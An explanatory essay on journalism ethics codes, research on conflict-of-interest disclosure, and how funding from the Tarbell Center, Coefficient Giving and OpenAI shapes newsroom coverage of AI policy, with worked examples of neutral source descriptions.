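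Magazines often disclose support for individual articles. CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026), an account of how the SPJ drafted its new code, ends by acknowledging support from the Craig Newmark Center for Journalism Ethics and Security. Readers learn who helped pay for the article and can roughly infer why from the centre's name. They would have to ask how much the centre paid and whether anyone there saw a draft.

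### Keeping funders out of editorial decisions

Under the 2014 SPJ code, journalists were to deny favoured treatment to "advertisers, donors or any other special interests". The Institute for Nonprofit News requires a firewall between news decisions and all sources of revenue. Its members may accept money to cover a particular topic, but they must keep control of the coverage and may not give the donor a right to review it.

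The American Press Institute, which advises news organisations, published guidance on such grants in 2016 for funders and newsrooms. It recommends that they put their understanding in writing, that newsrooms be open about who funds them, and that funders stay out of editorial decisions.

The Associated Press works with foundations, and its *Standards for working with outside groups* requires any newsroom partner to align with its news values. Its foundation-supported climate stories carry a notice that the AP alone is responsible for the content. Reuters journalists may not change their coverage to suit the company's commercial interests. A colleague from outside the newsroom can still complain that a story is wrong or unbalanced, and editors must look into the complaint if it is well argued.

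A funder can influence which subjects get covered even when a firewall is in place. If a foundation pays five newspapers to hire reporters on the dangers of AI, readers will probably see more articles about those dangers, even if nobody at the foundation reads them before publication. A company that paid for five reporters on AI in medicine would shift coverage in the other direction. This effect is close to the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner describe in research, and is one reason people argue over the Tarbell Center's funding of a journalist at NBC News. Editors can reduce it by paying for other AI coverage themselves.

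### Telling readers what stake a source has

Reporters can use sources who have conflicts of interest. They have to talk to lobbyists and company executives to learn what those people want, and under the codes they need only give audiences enough information to judge these sources. The 2014 SPJ code entitled the public to "as much information as possible to judge the reliability and motivations of sources". Reuters tells its journalists to give as much context and detail as they can about both named and anonymous sources.

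The BBC's 2019 Editorial Guidelines warn staff against assuming that academics, charities and think tanks are unbiased, and tell them to give audiences relevant information about contributors' affiliations, funding and viewpoints. This guidance fits AI policy stories especially well because it applies to corporate and philanthropic funding alike, covering both a professor with a Google grant and an analyst with a Coefficient Giving grant.

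Disclosure matters most when the source is anonymous, because readers can't look up the person's funding. The Associated Press' *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* calls for describing the source as specifically as possible and, when relevant, giving the source's motive for disclosing the information. "An OpenAI employee who opposes the company's position on the bill" is much better than "a person familiar with the matter", which leaves out nearly everything a reader would need, and it doesn't reveal who the source is if many employees hold that view.

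Reporters don't have space for every grant on a professor's CV, so they have to decide which interests are relevant. A reasonable test is whether the funder has a stake in the claim and whether readers have to take the speaker's word for it. A reporter can leave out a professor's Google grant when she explains what a neural network is, but should mention it when she predicts that a bill will drive AI companies abroad, because Google's position on the bill is then relevant.

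### Where the codes bind

The SPJ code is voluntary, and the society holds that under the First Amendment it cannot be legally enforced. Journalists can ignore it without losing the right to work as journalists. But many hundreds of newsrooms have adopted or adapted it, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Updating an Unenforceable Ethics Code in a Skeptical Age*, and an employer can make its own version a condition of the job.

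| Code or guidance | Whom it covers | What can happen to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| SPJ | Anyone who chooses to follow it | Criticism, unless an employer has adopted it |
| Reuters | Its journalists | Discipline, including dismissal for taking or offering payment for a story |
| Associated Press | Its employees | Action by the employer |
| The New York Times | Its staff, and freelancers through their contracts | Action by the employer, or the loss of future work |
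| BBC | Its staff and the producers it commissions | Action by the employer |
| Institute for Nonprofit News | Member newsrooms | Loss of membership |
| American Press Institute | Nobody; it gives advice | Nothing |

Even an employer's rules have limits. Reuters acknowledges that its policy on political activity "cannot be policed" and depends on trust. An archived edition of The New York Times' *Ethical Journalism* states that the handbook doesn't create an employment contract or list every possible conflict, and it leaves interpretation to senior editors. The Times can hold freelancers to their contracts, however. Its 2010 memo *To All New York Times Freelancers* reminded them that their contracts require them to follow the relevant parts of the ethics policy and avoid even the appearance of a conflict.

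Many people who write about AI policy have no such employer. A third of American journalists were freelance or self-employed in 2023, according to a Pew study cited in Boston 25 News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*. Kevin Bass's accusations against METR reached millions of people through a Substack author's account on X. Chris Vaccaro, then president of the SPJ, told CJR that the revised code could apply to "everybody creating content". Liz Kelly Nelson, who runs an organisation for independent journalists, was less sure the code was still relevant, because audiences have turned away from the institutions that produced such codes. Newsletter writers can partly address this doubt by publishing a page that lists their income from AI companies and philanthropists, their shares, and any funder's right to see their drafts.

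### Three sources in a story about an AI bill

Suppose a reporter is writing about a bill that would require outside audits of the largest AI developers. In this invented example, Google opposes the bill and Anthropic supports it. The reporter quotes three people:

| Source | Accurate phrase | Phrase loaded against the source | Phrase loaded in the source's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | "a computer scientist whose university laboratory receives research money from Google, which opposes the bill" | "a professor on Google's payroll" | "an independent academic" |
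| Coefficient Giving grantee | "an analyst at a think tank that gets half its budget from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work" | "a member of a billionaire's doomer network" | "a public-interest researcher" |
| Employee | "an Anthropic engineer who owns shares in the company, which supports the bill" | "an Anthropic insider who could get rich from the bill" | "a concerned engineer" |

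Describing a professor as "on Google's payroll" because Google gave her laboratory a grant wrongly implies that Google pays her salary. Her university pays her, and the grant may pay for students and computers. The grant still matters because she might want Google to renew it. Saying that her laboratory received a grant from Google lets readers consider this without suggesting that she works for the company.

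Calling an analyst "a member of a billionaire's doomer network" because their think tank received a grant implies that they belong to an organisation that may not exist, and "doomer" ridicules their view before readers have heard it. An accurate description includes the share of the think tank's budget that comes from the funder, to show how much the think tank would lose if it offended them. A reporter who doesn't know the share should ask for it. If the think tank won't answer, the reporter can say so in the story.

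Because Anthropic supports this bill, the reporter may also want to mention that Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic. This disclosure needs its own sentence because it has to include his statement that the shares are now entirely in his foundation. Without that statement, readers would probably think he stood to profit personally.

Writing that the engineer "could get rich from the bill" assumes that the bill would raise the value of Anthropic's shares, and her owning some doesn't show that it would. A reporter who thinks the bill would help Anthropic should explain how and ask her about it.

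Flattering phrases are just as misleading, but they are easier to miss because they contain no insult. Calling a professor "an independent academic" hides a Google grant that "on Google's payroll" would exaggerate. If a reporter described the analyst's funding accurately but called the professor independent, only the analyst would appear to have a funder.

Verbs can bias a story in the same way. Reuters advises against "refute" and warns that words such as "fears" and "insists" can suggest that the journalist is taking sides. If the professor "insists" that audits will slow research and the analyst "explains" that they won't, the verbs lead readers to believe the analyst, so "said" is better for both.

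The reporter should also check what the three people told her. If the professor says an audit would cost $10 million a year, the cost of similar audits will help readers more than another detail about her funding.

### Whether disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure should help people discount biased advice, but it can also change the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with jars of coins. Estimators saw each of six jars briefly from a distance and earned more if they guessed its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jars more closely and gave the estimators written suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately. The others earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and only some of their estimators knew this.

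| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| High estimates, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| High estimates, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosing the conflict reduced the estimators' earnings and increased the advisers'. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by an extra $2.67 on average, but advisers whose conflict was disclosed had raised their suggestions by $4.00, so the estimates still rose by $1.33.

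Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. The advisers may have expected estimators to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

Later experiments gave mixed results. The same three researchers found a similar pattern in 2011 when people estimated house prices. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after their adviser disclosed a conflict, but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone else or people could decide in private. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters used a different advice game and reported their result in the title, *Disclosing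 Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (2013).

Advisers in the coin experiment also could not choose whether to have a conflict. Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers that choice in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), and those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to reject it. This may be the most useful effect of disclosure in AI policy. An academic who expects every article to mention her consulting fees from an AI company has a reason to turn them down.

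The coin results may not hold for news stories. A newspaper reader usually learns of the conflict from the reporter and makes up her mind alone, so she feels little of the social pressure that Sah and colleagues found. Experts also have reputations to lose, unlike strangers who meet once in a laboratory. Moral licensing could still occur if, for example, a lobbyist exaggerates more freely because everyone knows who she works for.

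### How readers use a disclosure

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American physicians summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied the quality and funding of each trial. Some summaries named a drug company as the funder, some named the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the rest named no funder. Of 503 physicians invited, 269 responded.

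The physicians' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a rigorous trial as after a middling one. Funding also affected their judgments. Compared with no mention of a funder, company funding lowered the odds that they would rate a trial as rigorous (odds ratio 0.63), have confidence in its results (0.71) and be willing to prescribe the drug (0.68). Compared with NIH funding, it cut the odds of willingness to prescribe almost in half (0.52, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.71). At that ratio, if 50 per cent of physicians would have prescribed a drug after an NIH trial, about 34 per cent would have done so after an otherwise identical company trial.

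The physicians discounted company-funded trials about as much when the trials were rigorous as when they were poor. Jeffrey Drazen, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, objected in an editorial that doctors should judge a trial by its design and data. He had a point, since large, careful trials are expensive and companies pay for many of them. But the discount isn't irrational, because a physician reading a single summary can't see the trials the company didn't publish.

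In a French experiment in 2014, Céline Buffel du Vaure and colleagues gave general practitioners summaries of real trials, with or without information about funding and conflicts of interest, and found no evidence of a large effect on the doctors' confidence in the conclusions. In another randomised trial, published in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues showed peer reviewers at a medical journal the authors' conflicts of interest, and the reviewers rated the papers about the same as reviewers who hadn't seen them. These results may differ from Kesselheim's because the physicians in that study read about invented drugs and had little besides the disclosures to judge by. Readers of AI policy news are often in a similar position.

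None of these studies shows that readers adjust their trust by the right amount when they learn of a conflict of interest. A reader who learns that Google funds a professor's laboratory may ignore the grant or dismiss everything the professor says. A reporter can help by including the professor's record, such as a time when she criticised Google, or by quoting an expert who has no tie to either side.

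Disclosure also can't give readers information they never received, such as a company's unpublished studies. If a foundation's grants have led a newspaper to run fewer stories about AI and jobs, readers can't learn from a list of donors what the missing stories would have contained.

Codes therefore tell journalists to avoid conflicts and to disclose only those they can't avoid. An editor who learns before publication that a reporter owns Nvidia shares can reassign the story, but disclosing the shares in a note at the end leaves readers to guess what another reporter would have written.

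## Outside money in newsrooms that cover AI

In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed nonprofits that criticised it. The reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains journalists, places them in newsrooms and pays their salaries. One of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, was among the groups in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and that NBC added a disclosure. OpenAI also funds news organisations, including some that report on it, which raises similar questions for editors.

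### The NBC story

The main claim of NBC's story about the OpenAI subpoenas was accurate. The Decoder and the San Francisco Standard also reported the subpoenas, and Krietzberg reported that OpenAI called them routine rather than denying them. OpenAI complained to NBC about the reporter's funding, not the reporting. In its headline, NBC said only that OpenAI had been accused of trying to silence its critics.

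NBC should still have disclosed the tie when it first published the story. The Future of Life Institute had an interest in how NBC portrayed OpenAI and had given money to the organisation that paid the reporter.

The tie was small. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, part of a database of AI safety grants, lists $150,000 from the institute, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* dates the gift to 2024. The gift is about 1.6 per cent of the $9.2 million Tarbell has received, excluding one very large grant in February 2026. Tarbell could easily have survived losing such a donor, which is a good reason to think the gift didn't affect the story. But NBC could have disclosed the gift in one sentence and let readers judge whether it mattered.

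Tarbell also had a less obvious link to OpenAI's critics through Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported both Tarbell and Encode, one of the nonprofits that received subpoenas. Manifund puts Tallinn's gifts to Tarbell at $2.1 million, 14 times what the institute gave. An editor who checks only whether a reporter's funders appear in a story will miss cases where a funder also gives money to people in the story.

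Tani writes that NBC added its disclosure "quietly". A dated note explaining the change would have been more open. He also mentions that Semafor, which published his article, had a Tarbell fellow but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

### What Tarbell's firewall covers

The Tarbell Center's fellowship lasts a year, with three months of training and nine months in a newsroom, and some fellows can stay for another year. Tarbell's *Fellowship* lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Applicants take a work test and an interview with Tarbell before any newsroom interviews them. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* quotes Tarbell as saying it looks for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment".

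Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani that a strict firewall separates its funding from the fellows' work and that "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, said fellows answer to the editors there. Coefficient Giving, Tarbell's largest funder, also says it is not involved in coverage decisions. Its spokeswoman, Naina Bajekal, used to be executive editor of Time, which has had four Tarbell fellows.

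Nobody has produced evidence that a donor ordered, changed or stopped a fellow's story. Tani found that some fellows had written positively about AI and others had criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. A firewall is a good answer to the accusation that donors dictate articles.

Even with a firewall, donors can still affect how much coverage AI gets and who reports it. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow in September 2025, a month before it announced major layoffs. An editor who is losing staff can get a free reporter from Tarbell, but only to cover AI. Tarbell also draws up the list of candidates the editor chooses from.

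The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It listed stories on chatbots and self-harm, data security, deepfakes, cheating, prejudice in AI models and the energy use of data centres. Many of these are the present harms that Deborah Raji and others feared the same donors would push off the agenda. The Examiner didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also write about chatbots and data centres. A better test of the accusation would compare fellows' articles with those of other technology reporters at the same outlets.

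Tarbell depends on very few donors, as its critics say. Manifund counts $26 million in gifts since 2022, 89 per cent of it from Coefficient Giving. Tarbell could hardly survive in its present form without that money. Tani thinks editors should hesitate before accepting journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view on such an important story. Local newspapers and small newsletters might reasonably reply that without outside money they would have no AI reporter at all.

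### Disputes in 2026

*Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (Briceno, August 2026) accused Time, The Verge and others of not telling readers about Tarbell's funding. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Tarbell asks newsrooms to disclose its support. A stricter policy would make disclosure a condition of the money, so that readers of every host outlet got the same information.

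Some articles disclose their outside funding. Tarbell gives individual journalists grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for stories in six areas, including AI companies, labour, military uses and China, according to Otoibhi's *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting*. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, named for its estimate of the average cost per article, quotes the credit line that readers see: "This story was supported by a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism." Dossier complains that most readers scroll past this line and have never heard of Tarbell. It has a point, since readers learn little from a name if they don't know who is behind it. Newsrooms could fix this by adding "which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work" to the credit line.

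Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell promised newsrooms at least $10 million in October, to be spent by the end of 2027. It had committed about $400,000 in grants over the previous four years. Of the new money, the first $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, an NPR podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and another $250,000 went to an NPR desk that covers AI, money and power. Crosson described a second firewall between Tarbell and the newsrooms it pays. One of the best tests of that firewall would be whether the NPR desk investigates Coefficient Giving, an obvious subject for it.

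Some journalists who help Tarbell choose grantees have also benefited from its money. A grant listing on Creative Writing News names Newton and Timothy B. Lee, the editor of the newsletter Understanding AI, as members of an "independent panel" that judges applications for reporting grants. Tarbell later funded Newton's podcast, and also paid the salary of a reporter at Lee's newsletter. This money came from programmes separate from the reporting grants, and there is no sign that either man judged his own application. But calling the panel "independent" overstates the two men's distance from Tarbell.

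The angriest dispute followed reports linking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a woman with alleged ties to Chinese intelligence. Transformer, Tarbell's newsletter, called for his resignation on 9 November, and he resigned three days later. According to Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), the Wall Street Journal then walked back important parts of its reporting, and Nvidia reinstated him. Freedom Bunker complains that *Machine Gods* devoted five of its first 11 episodes to the affair and that Transformer's article had no funding note.

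Amuse on X's *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?* reports that four Tarbell fellows at four publications wrote about Huang on 10 November, and treats this as a coordinated campaign. But Tarbell had 24 working fellows, all paid to cover AI, and Huang, who heads the leading AI chip maker, was involved in a scandal that the New York Times had broken without any of them. It is unsurprising that several wrote about him. To show coordination, the article would need messages between the fellows, or evidence that they covered Huang much more than other AI reporters did.

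The same article more usefully notes that two of the fellows quoted the same expert, from the Foundation for American Innovation, which lists both Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as supporters. As with Tallinn and Encode, one donor helped fund both the reporter and the source. The expert may still be right about chips, but a reader who saw him quoted in two papers might have thought the stories had independent support.

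Transformer's call for Huang to resign is a harder case for disclosure. The newsletter promises to disclose when it covers its funders, and Nvidia isn't one of them. But Nvidia and Anthropic were on opposite sides of the dispute over chip exports to China, and the foundation behind most of Coefficient's grants probably owns Anthropic shares. Although the link is remote, a sentence about it would have been worth including because the article called for a particular person to lose his job.

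### What AI companies give

OpenAI has made at least four kinds of arrangement with news organisations and journalism schools: grants, free use of its products, direct funding of newsrooms and licences for their articles.

| Recipient | Year | What it gets | Purpose or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Journalism Project, which funds local nonprofit newsrooms | 2023 | $5 million and $5 million in credits for OpenAI's products | Experiments with AI |
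| American Journalism Project | 2026 | $5 million and $3 million in credits over two years | Shared AI tools for newsrooms |
| Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism | 2024 | $5 million and $5 million in credits, with Microsoft paying half | AI specialists at metropolitan newspapers and other local outlets |
| Axios | 2025 | An undisclosed sum for three years | Four new local newsrooms, with access to Axios stories for OpenAI |
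| Two journalism schools, at CUNY and Northwestern | 2026 | More than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions | Use by graduate students and staff |
| Associated Press | 2023 | Access to OpenAI's tools and expertise | A two-year licence to part of its archive |

OpenAI's two grants to the American Journalism Project and its half of the Lenfest programme come to $23 million, nearly as much as Tarbell has received from all its donors. But $10.5 million of OpenAI's total is credits, which probably cost the company less than their face value. The total excludes Axios and all licensing deals.

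Most of this money doesn't pay for reporting on AI. Each outlet in the Lenfest programme gets $500,000 to employ an AI specialist for two years, who works on projects such as searching archives or selling advertising, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project*. The programme includes no licensing terms. The American Journalism Project had passed grants to 31 local newsrooms by July 2026, when OpenAI renewed its support, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. The project's newsrooms have used AI to analyse data, translate articles and write to donors. The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* says that philanthropy for journalism must protect editorial independence, "both real and perceived".

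OpenAI's deal with Axios pays for newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, so it comes closest to funding ordinary news coverage. Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, had earlier criticised the "welfare-state mentality" of media companies that beg OpenAI and Google for money. He told Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, that "nothing we do depends on OpenAI". That is hard to reconcile with his estimate that a local newsroom takes about three years to get near profitability, which is also how long OpenAI will pay. But he said Axios planned to keep the four newsrooms open if the money stopped.

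AI companies can stop funding newsrooms. Facebook and Google each committed more than $250 million to journalism over three years, but by 2023 Facebook's parent, Meta, had ended most of its funding, according to CJR's *AI, the media, and the lessons of the past* (2023). Asked whether AI companies might do the same, Sarabeth Berman, who runs the American Journalism Project, said it was "totally a possibility". An editor who fears losing the money might hesitate to pursue a hostile investigation of OpenAI, even if nobody at the company mentions the funding.

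A licence is different from a grant because the publisher is selling something. VandeHei compares it to any other sale, which the publisher accepts if the price seems fair. A licence still gives the publisher an interest in OpenAI's goodwill, especially when it is about to expire. Suing the company creates the opposite interest. The New York Times and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital are suing OpenAI over copyright, so they could gain money from a ruling against a company their reporters cover. Newspapers should tell readers about such a lawsuit just as they would about a licence.

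OpenAI has also funded work on journalistic ethics. It gave a grant in 2023 to help launch New York University's Ethics and Journalism Initiative, whose subjects include AI and journalism, according to OpenAI (2026). When Tani asked a media ethics expert about Tarbell, the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

### Who chooses the reporter and the subject

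| Funding | Who chooses the reporter | Who chooses the subject | Whether readers are told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell fellowship | Tarbell makes a shortlist and the newsroom picks from it | Tarbell limits it to AI; editors assign the stories | Inconsistently |
| Tarbell reporting grants | Journalists apply and a panel selects | The journalist, within Tarbell's areas | Through a credit line on at least some stories |
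| OpenAI's funding of Axios | Axios | Axios, within local news | Yes, in a note on stories about OpenAI's media deals |
| Lenfest programme | No reporter; the outlet hires an AI specialist | No reporting subject | OpenAI and Lenfest announced it |

Tarbell's donors are closer to AI coverage than OpenAI is, because their money pays the person who writes it. OpenAI has the stronger motive to want favourable stories, since they could help its sales and its case against regulation. It also has a relationship with the publisher, who can hire and fire the editor. Any pressure through the publisher would affect which investigations the editor approves, so an honest reporter may never notice it. Neither kind of money is clearly worse for readers, and some outlets take both. The Seattle Times, for example, is one of Tarbell's partner newsrooms and has an AI specialist through the Lenfest programme.

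The funder's identity matters less if someone else chooses the subject. Microsoft gave $500,000 to a fellowship that will place reporters across Washington state, according to Kent Reporter's *More details, and friction, around Washington news fellowship* (2026). As with Tarbell, newsrooms pick from candidates chosen by the organisers. But these reporters will cover local civic news rather than AI. Newsrooms also normally pay half their salary in the first year and more after that, which gives editors a good reason to refuse a reporter they don't need.

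Other funders of AI reporting also have views on AI. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that gives nine journalists up to $25,000 each, accuses technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". It prefers stories about AI's current effects, and it now requires fellows to plan how communities and policymakers will use their findings (Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*). Amuse on X calls Tarbell "a lobbying operation with bylines" because Tarbell's grant criteria list "catalyzing policy change" as a success. By that standard, the Pulitzer Center and many investigative newspapers that hope to change a law are lobbying operations too. Lobbyists start with a particular law that their client wants, but the quoted criterion doesn't name one.

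### Disclosures that readers see now

Axios ends its July 2026 article about OpenAI's grants by disclosing its own ties to the company. Axios says that OpenAI can use part of its archive, helps fund its expansion into several cities and provides it with some AI tools, and adds that "Axios has editorial independence". This disclosure is a good model because it tells readers what each side gets and appears in the article where they need it. It would be better if it also included how much OpenAI pays, or at least what share of the local newsrooms' budget that covers.

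Transformer discloses its funding mainly on a permanent page, *Editorial standards and ethics*, which states that the newsletter is a project of Tarbell, that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that it keeps its editorial independence. The page also says that the newsletter has core views about AI, which is more than most news organisations disclose. But someone who follows a link to a single article, such as the one about Huang, may never open the page.

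Newton disclosed a personal tie to Anthropic on his 18 November podcast, where his guest was Ben Buchanan, a former official who helped design the American limits on chip exports. Newton told listeners that Buchanan advises Anthropic and added, "My fiance works there as well", as quoted by Freedom Bunker.

Disclosures also need updating when a newsroom's funding changes. In Understanding AI's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*, Lee told paying subscribers that Tarbell had supported his reporter Kai Williams until the previous Friday and that their subscriptions now paid Williams's salary.
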